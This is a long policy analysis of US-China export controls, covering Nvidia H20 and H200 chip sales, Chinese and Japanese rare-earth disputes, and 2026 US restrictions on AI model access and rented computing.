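In July 2025 the US government again allowed Nvidia to sell Chinese companies the H20, a slower processor designed for China, and in 2026 it also allowed the much more powerful H200. Chinese officials nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the H20 and let in only a small share of the H200s. China's commitment to domestic chips therefore persisted after Washington eased its controls, which suggests that the controls were not its only cause. However, Washington had loosened them only partly and could tighten them again at any time.

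### A ban, a reversal and a better chip

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter (Nvidia, 2025). It could not ship another $2.5 billion's worth, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for supplies it had committed to buy.

The government reversed course about three months later. In July it began issuing licences for approved Chinese buyers (Fortune, 2025), and in August it announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would hand over 15% of the proceeds.

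By then Chinese officials were discouraging purchases. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reportedly summoned Nvidia over allegations that the H20 contained backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to get into the chip. According to The Diplomat's *Is It Too Late for the US to Change Its Chip Strategy*, the regulator also called in Tencent and ByteDance, pressed them to justify their H20 purchases and urged them to prioritize domestic chips.

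H20 sales never recovered. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that they could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if geopolitical issues receded (Fortune, 2025). *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (Motley Fool, 2025) records her later explanation that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" because of geopolitics and stronger competition in China. Nvidia sold about $60 million of H20s under the new licences, compared with the $7.1 billion's worth it had sold or been ready to ship in the quarter of the ban.

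President Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025, and in December he said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a better chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) dates the formal rule to January 2026, when the Commerce Department began to review applications case by case, subject to security and supply conditions. The government collects its share as a tariff on the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan and which pass through the United States on their way to China.

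By May the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

That month Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train AI models. The officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference, which means running a trained model. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s.

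On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China but did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Possible reasons include Beijing's import limits and pressure at home; CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) describes heightened scrutiny of the company's China sales. The months before the halt are therefore better evidence of what Beijing wanted than the halt itself.

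### Approved, ordered and delivered

The table gives the best available figures up to early December 2026. Several come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| **Allowed by Washington** | Licences for some buyers from July 2025 | Ten buyers, up to 100,000 chips each |
| **Allowed by Beijing** | No known quota, but officials discouraged purchases | Possibly fewer than 200,000 in total |
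| **Ordered** | At least 700,000 | Total unknown; about 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong |
| **Delivered** | About $60 million's worth | About 10,000 each to several companies |

The Diplomat, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports 700,000 orders for H20s, which is hard to reconcile with Kress's statement that large orders never materialized. Chinese companies may have dropped their plans after the regulator called them in. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allows each company up to 100,000 H200s, most of which must stay outside the mainland.

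The other H200 figures are from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The Hong Kong stockpile looks too large to fit the sales in Nvidia's accounts. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, while the estimated stockpile of 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Buyers may have paid for some of the stockpile through offices in other countries, or the estimate may be too high.

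Even so, Beijing seems to have given up a great deal of computing power. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 80,000 H200s would roughly match Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power at Huawei's whole Horinger site. If the Hong Kong figure is right, more than seven times that much was in storage while Chinese developers were short of chips. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

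In a regulatory filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia said that Chinese restrictions had left it unable to sell all the H200 products that its American licences covered. It took a $0.4 billion charge related to the H200 in the first half of its financial year, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

### Why Beijing held back

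Chinese buyers had good reason to fear another cut-off. A company that ordered H20s in March 2025 could have lost its delivery in April, even though the chip was designed to satisfy American rules. The licences that followed gave buyers little more security. On 29 November 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said Washington would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

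Chinese officials also said they worried about hidden tracking. A bill before Congress in 2025, the Chip Security Act, would have required tracking systems in exported chips so that American officials could monitor their use in China. Its sponsors saw this as a precaution, but a device that shows whether someone has diverted a chip also shows where China keeps its computing power. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether it might do other things too, such as shut the chip down. Sending every H200 through the United States cannot have eased these suspicions.

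Protecting domestic chipmakers explains the 2026 import policy better than fear of spying does. Officials allowed H200s for training and discouraged them for inference, even though a backdoor would be at least as dangerous in a chip used to train a company's best model as in one used to answer customers' questions. Chinese chips are weakest at training, while The Diplomat reports that Huawei's Ascend 910C rivals the H20 at inference.

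Chinese chipmakers had a growing business to protect, and several hundred thousand H20s would have competed directly with their products. By early 2026 Alibaba had reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E processors, which it claims are comparable to the H20. At least nine Chinese companies had passed 10,000 AI chips in shipments or orders, according to CSIS.

American officials gave Beijing a further reason for caution when they explained why they were willing to sell. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We want to keep having the Chinese using the ..." (the chips and software that an AI system runs on), because they still relied on it. This stated aim of keeping China dependent gave Beijing an obvious reason to look for other suppliers.

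Glaser's reasoning implies that the easing should have done little to change Chinese opinion. The United States might have allowed H20 sales because it had given up on containment, or because it still wanted to contain China and thought that Chinese dependence would give it more leverage than a ban. Lutnick's explanation made the second motive easy to believe.

### Would selling more chips keep China dependent?

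The argument for selling rests mostly on software. Developers write programs for Nvidia chips with CUDA, the company's programming system, and must rework them to run on Chinese chips. The Diplomat estimates that immature software and weaker support add 30–50% to the maintenance costs of the Chinese alternatives. As long as Chinese developers keep using CUDA, they have less reason to improve Huawei's software, and Washington can still threaten to withhold Nvidia's chips.

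Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued to congressional committees in December 2026 that restrictions on American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected market in which to expand and set standards. He compared this with the American failure to lead in 5G. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes the opposite view, writing in July that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." Both have a commercial stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want them.

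Much of their disagreement depends on whether an imported chip replaces a Chinese one. If Chinese factories can sell every AI chip they make, an imported H200 adds to China's computing power and takes few sales from Huawei. High prices on the unofficial market suggest that they could in late 2026, which favours Amodei's position in the short run.

Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period, because Chinese software will improve with use and has already begun to. Tao reports that the open-source project vLLM Ascend lets developers run DeepSeek's V4-Pro model on several Huawei systems. Beijing's planners are steering inference towards Chinese chips, which is creating the protected market that Huang warned about. His remedy of more American licences is also less useful when Chinese officials refuse to admit the chips.

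### Companies and planners

China's big AI companies would buy far more from Nvidia if they could. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow. At list price, the cards would come to more than $35 billion, nearly fifteen times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October.

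Chinese planners want these companies to switch to domestic chips, even if that slows them down. CSIS reports that the government encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and was planning to cap the number of advanced AI chips they could import. It also quotes the view that "escaping this chokehold is more important in the long run" than any temporary advance. Alibaba has interests on both sides because it buys Nvidia chips and makes its own.

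The arithmetic from the opening section helps explain why companies and planners disagree. In that example, a cut-off cost 100 and running a finished substitute cost 5 more than importing, so a country would abandon the substitute only if the chance of a cut-off fell below 5%. After the events of April 2025, no Chinese planner could believe the risk was that low.

The extra cost is probably higher for AI chips because the domestic ones are worse. Suppose it is 20, again an invented number. The country should then keep its substitute if the chance of a cut-off is above 20%. A single company might lose only 40 in a cut-off, since its Chinese competitors would lose the same chips, so it should prefer domestic chips only if the risk is above 50%. If the planner and the company both think the risk is 30%, the planner will want domestic chips and the company will want Nvidia's. Both are being rational,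 and the planner can get the company to use domestic chips only through subsidies or orders.

The same reasoning helps explain the exception for training. China does not yet have an adequate substitute for the H200 in training, so keeping the chip out would reduce its computing power while protecting little of its existing investment. In inference, by contrast, large-scale imports could take customers from existing Chinese products.

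As a result, Chinese suppliers have gained a large share of their domestic market. TrendForce, a market research firm, projected that they would have 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS, and The Diplomat cites a projection of 55% by 2027. Huang has said that Nvidia's share fell from 95% to 50% over the Biden years.

These shares reflect China's commitment more than its capability, since Beijing could quickly lower the domestic share by releasing the stockpile in Hong Kong. Many buyers have also had to accept fewer chips than they wanted, so a 50% share does not mean that Chinese factories could supply the whole market.

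### Entrenchment, industrial policy or bargaining

China kept pushing for domestic chips after the United States eased its controls. But the easing was partial and revocable, which makes it a poor test of whether the push would persist without controls, as discussed in the opening section. Nvidia still needed licences, paid the US government a share of its sales and faced hostile members of Congress. Chinese officials might have behaved differently if they had trusted the easing to last.

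One explanation for Beijing's behaviour is that the earlier controls entrenched its commitment to self-sufficiency in chips. Beijing had subsidised chipmakers for years before 2022, yet it let Chinese companies buy nearly all their AI chips from Nvidia. After three years of restrictions, it was turning down chips that those companies badly wanted. After the 2023 controls, CSIS concluded that Chinese views of the United States as a reliable supplier had "understandably changed" and that the old chip trade was unlikely to return.

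Industrial policy could have produced the same change without American controls. A government that wants to protect a new industry has little reason to block imports until the industry has something to sell, and before 2022 Chinese AI chips were hardly competitive. CSIS describes long-standing Chinese efforts to get domestic buyers to replace American chips in their designs. In May 2023, after a security review, China also barred operators of key infrastructure from buying the products of Micron, an American memory maker. But this came seven months after the October 2022 controls, so it may have been retaliation.

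Beijing may also have been bargaining for better chips. It discouraged purchases of the H20, and within five months Washington offered the H200. Trump had also signalled that he might allow a weakened version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips. A Chinese negotiator could have concluded that refusing one chip would help get a better one. Case-by-case import licences suit bargaining because officials can grant more as soon as they get what they want. But Huang had spent months lobbying for the H200, so the better offer may have had little to do with Chinese resistance. And Beijing continued to hold back most of the H200s after the offer.

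Bargaining probably affected how many chips Beijing let in and when, but it does not explain the preference for Chinese chips in inference. Entrenchment and industrial policy both explain it, and they are hard to separate because the controls made an existing policy more urgent. Most likely, Beijing would eventually have protected its AI chipmakers anyway, and the controls led it to do so earlier and at greater sacrifice.

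Later decisions could help distinguish between the explanations. If Washington offered Blackwell chips under a long contract with real penalties for non-delivery, a government that had been bargaining would quickly let in large numbers. One that mainly feared a cut-off would let them in gradually as its trust grew. A government protecting its industry would keep them out wherever Chinese chips could do the work. The order for RTX Pro 5500 cards offers an earlier test. If those cards suit inference, they compete with the chips that China makes best, and letting in all 3 million would be strong evidence against the industrial-policy explanation.

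A draft limit on AI chip imports dated before October 2022 would also help, because it would show that officials had planned one before the controls. A comparison of how Beijing treats American and other foreign suppliers of the same kind of chip would be even more useful. If Beijing restricted only the American suppliers, fear of Washington would be the more likely motive, while equal limits on all foreign suppliers would point to a desire to protect domestic chipmakers.

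## China's rare-earth controls and the response of Japan and the United States

In rare earths the roles are reversed, and China is the supplier that other countries fear losing. It held up shipments to Japan for nearly two months in 2010, and in 2025 it restricted exports worldwide. Japan has been trying to reduce its dependence since 2010, so its commitment has outlasted the restriction that prompted it. But Japan was still badly exposed when China restricted supplies again in 2026.

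### Why refining is the chokepoint

Rare earths are 17 metals, most of which are fairly common in the earth's crust. Their most important use is in permanent magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Neodymium and praseodymium give these magnets their strength, and small amounts of dysprosium or terbium keep them working at high temperatures. Dysprosium and terbium are heavy rare earths, which are scarcer than light rare earths.

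Rare earths occur together and are so chemically similar that separating them takes a long series of solvent baths. China mines about 70% of the world's rare earths, and its share of the later stages is even larger. *From “Apprentice” to Practitioner* (Gong, 2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that China refines about 91% of the rare earths used in magnets and makes 94% of permanent magnets. A country that opens a mine may therefore still have to send its ore to China for refining.

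China's position is strongest in heavy rare earths. Southern China has shallow clay deposits that are rich in them, and miners can extract the metals cheaply with chemicals, though this damages the environment considerably. Neighbouring Myanmar also sends all its rare-earth ore to China.

### What happened in 2010

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. Japan arrested the captain and on 19 September extended his detention. Two days later Japanese companies began to report that rare-earth shipments had stopped. Some shipments resumed soon after Japan released the captain on 25 September, but delays continued into November. China never announced an embargo, and *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* is one of several articles that question whether it imposed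 one.

Sceptics point out that China had set export quotas since 1999, reduced them every year from 2005, and cut them sharply in July 2010, two months before the collision. They also cite trade figures that show no clear drop in Japan's imports that autumn.

Wang, Cook and Teixeira respond in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* that these figures combine cheap light metals with valuable heavy ones, and that a monthly total can hide a stoppage of a week or two. Traders had not expected exporters to use up their quotas before late October. When the Japanese government surveyed the industry in late September, all 31 firms that traded in rare earths reported obstacles. China's commerce minister, Chen Deming, suggested on television that Chinese businesses might be pausing shipments out of patriotism.

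The survey and the timing are good evidence that Chinese officials held up shipments, though nobody has measured how much Japan lost. Wang and colleagues think Beijing acted opportunistically, using controls it had built mainly for industrial and environmental reasons. The Japanese government had no doubt at the time that China was holding up exports. On 28 September a cabinet minister, Banri Kaieda, spoke of a "de-facto export prohibition".

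### Japan's fifteen-year effort

In October 2010 the Japanese government assembled a ¥100 billion package, then worth about $1.2 billion. According to the World Economic Forum's *How Japan solved its rare earth minerals dependency issue* (2023), the money went towards using less rare earth, finding substitutes, recycling, buying into foreign mines and building a stockpile. Terazawa, the trade official who compiled the package, faced criticism for asking for too much. "I was determined that Japan never repeat this incident," he said later in a Khaleej Times article.

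Japan's state minerals agency, JOGMEC, did much of the investing. It joined the trading house Sojitz in backing Lynas, an Australian mining company which, according to Quartz, it rescued from collapse. RUSI's *Japan’s Responses to China’s Supply Chain Dominance* reports that Japanese companies at first stockpiled so hurriedly that they worsened a price bubble lasting more than a year.

Judging by the timing, the cut-off prompted much of this effort but not all of it. Ifri-CIGS (2012) notes that reducing the use of rare earths had been a Japanese research priority for nearly five years by 2012, so that work began around 2007, before the cut-off. But JOGMEC, founded in 2004, turned to rare earths only after the 2010 cut-off, and the ¥100 billion package followed within weeks of it.

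China's quota cuts were already making rare earths scarcer, so Japan would probably have diversified somewhat even without the cut-off. The United States is a rough comparison, since it faced the same quotas and high prices but suffered much less from the cut-off. The American company Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California, but went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell again. Lynas survived the same slump with Japanese support. This suggests that high prices can be enough to get a mine opened, but that keeping it open through a slump may require support from a government that still remembers the shortage.

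Japan passes the persistence test more clearly than any other country in these cases. The stoppage ended within two months, and China lost a case over its quotas at the World Trade Organization in 2014, yet Japan kept financing foreign suppliers. The figures for Japan's dependence on China show more mixed results. The figures for 2018 onwards come from the World Economic Forum and from TrendForce's *Japan Reportedly Develops Tech to Cut Heavy Rare Earth Use*.

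| Chinese share | Year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 90% | 2010 | Japan's rare-earth imports (World Economic Forum) |
| 82% | 2010 | Imports directly from China (Ifri-CIGS) |
| About 50% | 2018 | Metals only, without compounds (TrendForce) |
| 60% | 2023 | Japan's rare-earth imports (World Economic Forum) |
| 63% | 2024 | Metals only, without compounds (TrendForce) |
| 100% | Mid-2020s | Heavy rare earths (TrendForce) |

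Japan also halved its consumption of rare earths between 2010 and 2023. If its imports fell by the same proportion, its purchases from China fell by about two-thirds, because China's share also dropped from 90% to 60%. But China's share of the metals rose again after 2018, which suggests that Japanese manufacturers returned to Chinese suppliers while their government was still funding alternatives. Japan had made almost no progress in reducing its dependence on China for heavy rare earths.

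### The second cut-off

Japan's efforts did not protect it in January 2026, when China tightened its controls on dual-use exports to Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan angered Beijing. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports that Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan fell by 78% in the first two months. In 2023 the World Economic Forum had suggested that Japan's efforts had "arguably" protected it from another embargo.

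Japan's imports of heavy rare earths fell most, as its total dependence on China for them would suggest. Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026), citing Japanese official statistics, puts dysprosium imports at 13 tons in the first half of the year. Magnet imports fell less. China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026) reports that China shipped 212 tons of magnets to Japan in August, 17.1% less than a year earlier, after a 52.2% fall in July.

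Chinese officials did not try to stop Japanese industry altogether. They sometimes granted a licence when they learned that a shortage might close a car factory, according to people who spoke to the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. 凤凰网's *日媒关注：中国对日美稀土出口大幅下降，6月对日钇出口降至零* (2026), a Chinese account of the Nikkei report, explains that this practice kept Japanese firms from giving up Chinese supplies entirely and encouraged them to press their government for better relations. Howard Lutnick gave a similar reason for selling Nvidia chips to China.

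Japan responded by extending its old programme:

- In January 2026 the government set aside ¥39 billion for JOGMEC to invest in foreign mines and smelters, according to Adnkronos' *Japan to Spend 39 B. Yen to Diversify Rare Earth Supplies* (2026).
- In March Lynas agreed to reserve 75% of its heavy rare-earth oxides for Japan, as Caixin Global (2026) reported.
- The government has also allocated ¥16.4 billion to recovering rare earths from deep-sea mud (Firstpost's *Japan wakes up to rare earth race, taps deep-sea mud*). The trade ministry, METI, announced a successful extraction test in February but did not yet know whether mining the mud would pay.

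The Lynas agreement was possible because Japan had kept the company in business through the slump. The agreement addresses the most serious remaining weakness, but it came more than fifteen years after the first cut-off.

### Move and countermove in 2025

China's dispute with the United States developed much faster. On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced very high tariffs, calling the American trade deficit a national emergency. Two days later China began requiring licences for exports of seven medium and heavy rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. Its commerce ministry describes rare-earth controls as a normal way to protect national security and prevent the spread of weapons. But the requirement applied to buyers in every country, and car factories in Europe soon ran short of magnets.

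In mid-May the US Commerce Department issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, presenting the guidance as an explanation of existing rules. China then stopped all rare-earth exports, according to CSIS. Washington responded by sending individual companies letters that restricted sales to China of chip-design software, which three Western firms dominate, and of ethane, a raw material for plastics. It also suspended licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. Enterprise Products, an American ethane exporter, told investors that the Commerce Department saw an "unacceptable risk" of military use.

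CSIS finds no clear security reason for restricting ethane and treats both countries' measures as bargaining tools. Glaser's reasoning implies that the ethane rule should have changed Chinese opinion more than the software rule did, because a government worried only about Chinese weapons might restrict chip-design software but would be unlikely to restrict a raw material for plastics.

In a June deal, China agreed to license rare earths, and the United States agreed to lift its new restrictions and allow sales of Nvidia's H20. The deal helps explain why Washington reversed its ban on that chip. The limits on design software ended in early July, after about five weeks. CSIS reports that Beijing had meanwhile shifted funding to Chinese software firms, and that its urgency did not fade when American sales resumed. This is some evidence of entrenchment, but CSIS gives no budget figures, and Huawei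 had already been without American updates since 2019.

At the end of September the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Until then it had to name each affiliate, as it had done with Huawei's, and a listed company could set up a new subsidiary and keep buying. American officials said they were closing a loophole. The Chinese government saw the rule as a new attack, because it restricted thousands of companies at once and the June deal had at least implied that no more controls would follow.

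China announced much broader controls on 9 October. It added five more rare earths, processing equipment and know-how, some battery and graphite materials, and industrial diamonds. For the first time, its rare-earth rules also covered goods that factories in other countries made with Chinese rare earths. The commerce ministry said foreign organisations had passed such materials to military users. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff in response.

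The subsidiaries rule may have determined when China acted, but Chinese officials could hardly have drafted such a detailed system in ten days. They had probably prepared the system earlier, and the American rule gave them a reason to use it.

### A truce renewed for two months

Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the truce would last until 10 January 2027 while the governments explored a bigger deal (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026)). Both sides put the extension into effect on 9 November (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026); AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth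 controls until January* (2026)).

| Measure | Imposed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on dual-use goods for American military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Chinese restrictions on 16 American organisations | April 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
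| American limits on chip-design software | May 2025 | Lifted in July 2025 |
| American subsidiaries rule | September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese controls on five more rare earths and on foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The truce therefore left China with its most useful control. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) confirms that exporters still need a licence for each sale of the seven metals. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese trade researcher, Zhou Mi, who calls the latest suspension a sign of goodwill. A two-month suspension would give little reassurance to an American manufacturer planning a factory that would take years to build.

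### American money for mines and magnets

The US government made its largest commitment to rare earths in July 2025, a month after the first deal with China. The Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, the company that now runs Mountain Pass, and to lend it $150 million to separate heavy rare earths. According to the company's announcement, the department also guaranteed a price of $110 a kilogram for ten years for neodymium-praseodymium, the mixture that magnet makers use. If the market price is $60, for example, the department pays the other $50. The department promised to find buyers for everything a new magnet plant makes in its first ten years.

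The price guarantee protects MP Materials from the kind of slump that ruined Molycorp. It also commits the United States until the mid-2030s, whatever happens to the truce. However, the new plant will not start up until 2028, so most of the capability will come years after the funding.

On 20 October 2025, eleven days after China announced its broader controls, the United States and Australia signed an agreement in which each promised at least $1 billion for minerals projects within six months. A week later, the United States signed a similar agreement with Japan that set no fixed sum.

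Judging by the timing, China's controls did not start the American effort. The Defense Department said in March 2024 that it had awarded more than $439 million to rare-earth projects since 2020. But its purchase of stock in MP Materials alone nearly matched that total, and it had not previously offered the industry a price guarantee on this scale. The controls most likely made an existing programme larger and more urgent, an explanation that also fits Chinese chip policy after 2022.

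The effort has not yet solved the problem. In October 2026, Fulco wrote in *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit* that Chinese restrictions were still disrupting supplies to the Pentagon and commercial buyers.

### A control system on the American model

In the late 1990s, China used export controls mainly to prevent the spread of weapons. Its first comprehensive Export Control Law took effect in December 2020, a year and a half after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. CSIS describes the law as modelled heavily on the American system, with lists of controlled goods and restricted organisations. In 2023, China began requiring licences for exports of gallium, germanium and graphite. In December 2024, it banned most sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and claimed authority over resale by third countries,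 as the United States had long done.

Gong notes that the United States built its controls to deny technology to adversaries that could not retaliate in kind, while China wrote retaliation into its law. Article 48 allows "reciprocal measures" against any country that abuses export controls to harm China's security or interests. A separate "unreliable entity list" lets officials bar foreign companies from trading with China or investing there.

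Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues, in a report for the Dutch government, conclude that China built this system in response to American controls and intended it mainly for deterrence and coercion, with some benefit to industrial policy. The timing supports their conclusion. According to CSIS, the United States added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2014 to 2018, about 50 a year over the next four years, and 264 in 2024. The growth of China's system may be the clearest case of American restrictions provoking a new commitment, because China had nothing comparable before 2019. But China has also used the system in disputes unrelated to American technology policy, putting 20 Japanese organisations on its control list in February 2026 and 20 more in June.

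Some Chinese researchers want to restrict advanced technology as well as materials. In March 2026 a team led by Xianke Peng and Guobin Fan proposed a method for choosing technologies to control and selected 63 with it. The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* reports that these include encrypted quantum communication by satellite, electromagnetic catapults, perovskite solar cells and small AI computers.

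The team drew candidates from existing lists and patent records, including more than 215,000 patents in advanced materials alone, and then consulted experts. It judged each technology by three criteria:

- **Necessity:** how much the technology matters to China's industry and security.
- **Feasibility:** how mature it is and whether foreigners have an alternative.
- **Impact:** what a restriction would do to Chinese innovation, jobs and trade.

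The researchers took part of their method from American practice, including the use of advisory committees. Peng called the study "only an academic-level exploration", and the government has not adopted it. The list is therefore weak evidence of what China will restrict, but it shows that researchers close to the state now discuss exporting Chinese technology much as American officials have discussed exporting their own.

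### Whether mutual vulnerability restrained them

A more hopeful reading of the events of 2025 is that each government held something the other could not replace, so both stopped short of a full break. Both rounds of escalation ended within weeks. CSIS reports that Washington then effectively paused all new export controls that might affect China. Evenett (2026), in *Divide and Rule?*, found that China shipped more rare-earth magnets to the world in the six months after Busan than in the same months of any of the previous four years.

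This is good evidence that vulnerability shortened the crises, but vulnerability did not prevent them. The second began about three months after the first had ended, and in November 2026, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington proposed new limits on chips and rented computing. The way the crises ended may also encourage more of them. China gained access to the H20 after withholding rare earths, and the United States gained rare-earth licences after withholding design software. Under the deterrence model, these gains gave both governments reason to threaten again.

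The restraint also depends on a vulnerability that both are spending heavily to remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would gain 20 from restricting a rival and lose 60 if the rival retaliated. It should hold back if the chance of retaliation is above one-third. If new mines and factories cut that loss to 25, it should hold back only if the chance is above four-fifths. Separate supply chains might ease the security dilemma, as Lim and Ferguson suggested, but they would also give each country less reason not to cut the other off.

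Japan's experience in 2026 fits the hopeful view less easily. China restricted rare earths to Japan during its truce with the United States, although Chinese factories need Japanese chipmaking machines and materials. Gong expects China to keep choosing narrow targets, because every broad restriction gives the rest of the world a reason to find other suppliers. The licences for Japanese car factories fit that prediction. If Gong is right, fear of losing customers limits how far China goes, but China can still put considerable pressure on one country at a time.

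## The 2026 limits on AI models and rented computing

The controls on chips, machines and rare earths covered physical goods. In 2026 the US government also restricted finished AI models and time on rented chips, which people can use from another country without anything being shipped. A directive in June briefly barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two strongest models, which affected America's allies more than China. A rule in November required licences for data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and it could considerably widen the American lead in compute. Recent projections suggest that strict enforcement would also leave the United States further ahead in 2030 than looser rules would, unless the restrictions made Chinese chip output grow much faster.

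### The June directive

Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

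A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department acted after another company claimed that it could jailbreak the model, or get around its safeguards (Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*). Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It added that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government did not publish the letter or its evidence.

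The legal basis for the directive was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that might help build weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but never one this broad. In May 2025, it had announced that it would scrap a Biden-era rule on AI exports, arguing that the rule would burden American companies.

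The department soon lifted the controls. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back first (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*), and by 1 July Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

The directive did little to contain China because Anthropic had already shut Chinese companies out. Since September 2025 it had refused to serve customers in China or companies anywhere that were majority-owned by Chinese firms, as Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf. Customers in allied countries lost the most. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that businesses and government users there lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. The paper predicts that such models will become important for defending computer networks, which would make a sudden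 loss of access a security problem.

Most countries cannot solve this by building their own models. The cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and even at the lower rate it would rise 32-fold in five years. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind such models. The paper therefore recommends cheaper protections, including negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional computing and open-weight models that a government can run itself.

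Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so American restrictions on models could send allies to China's developers. Those allies would lose considerable capability. In July 2026 British and American government testers ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. But the US government cannot switch off a model that is already running on an ally's own machines. A government that adopted a Chinese model in June might keep using it long after 1 July, which would entrench Chinese technology in a country that the United States was not trying to contain.

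### A rule on rented chips

The November rule was aimed at China. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, exporters had needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever its data centre was. The rule covered the chips but not their use. A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia processors and rent time on them to a developer in Hangzhou, who could train models on chips that the developer's own company needed a licence to import.

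The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced the new rule on 15 November and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. It took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes three main changes:

- **Rented computing.** A data centre needs a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China (including Hong Kong), Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026) makes clear that this applies to data centres anywhere in the world.
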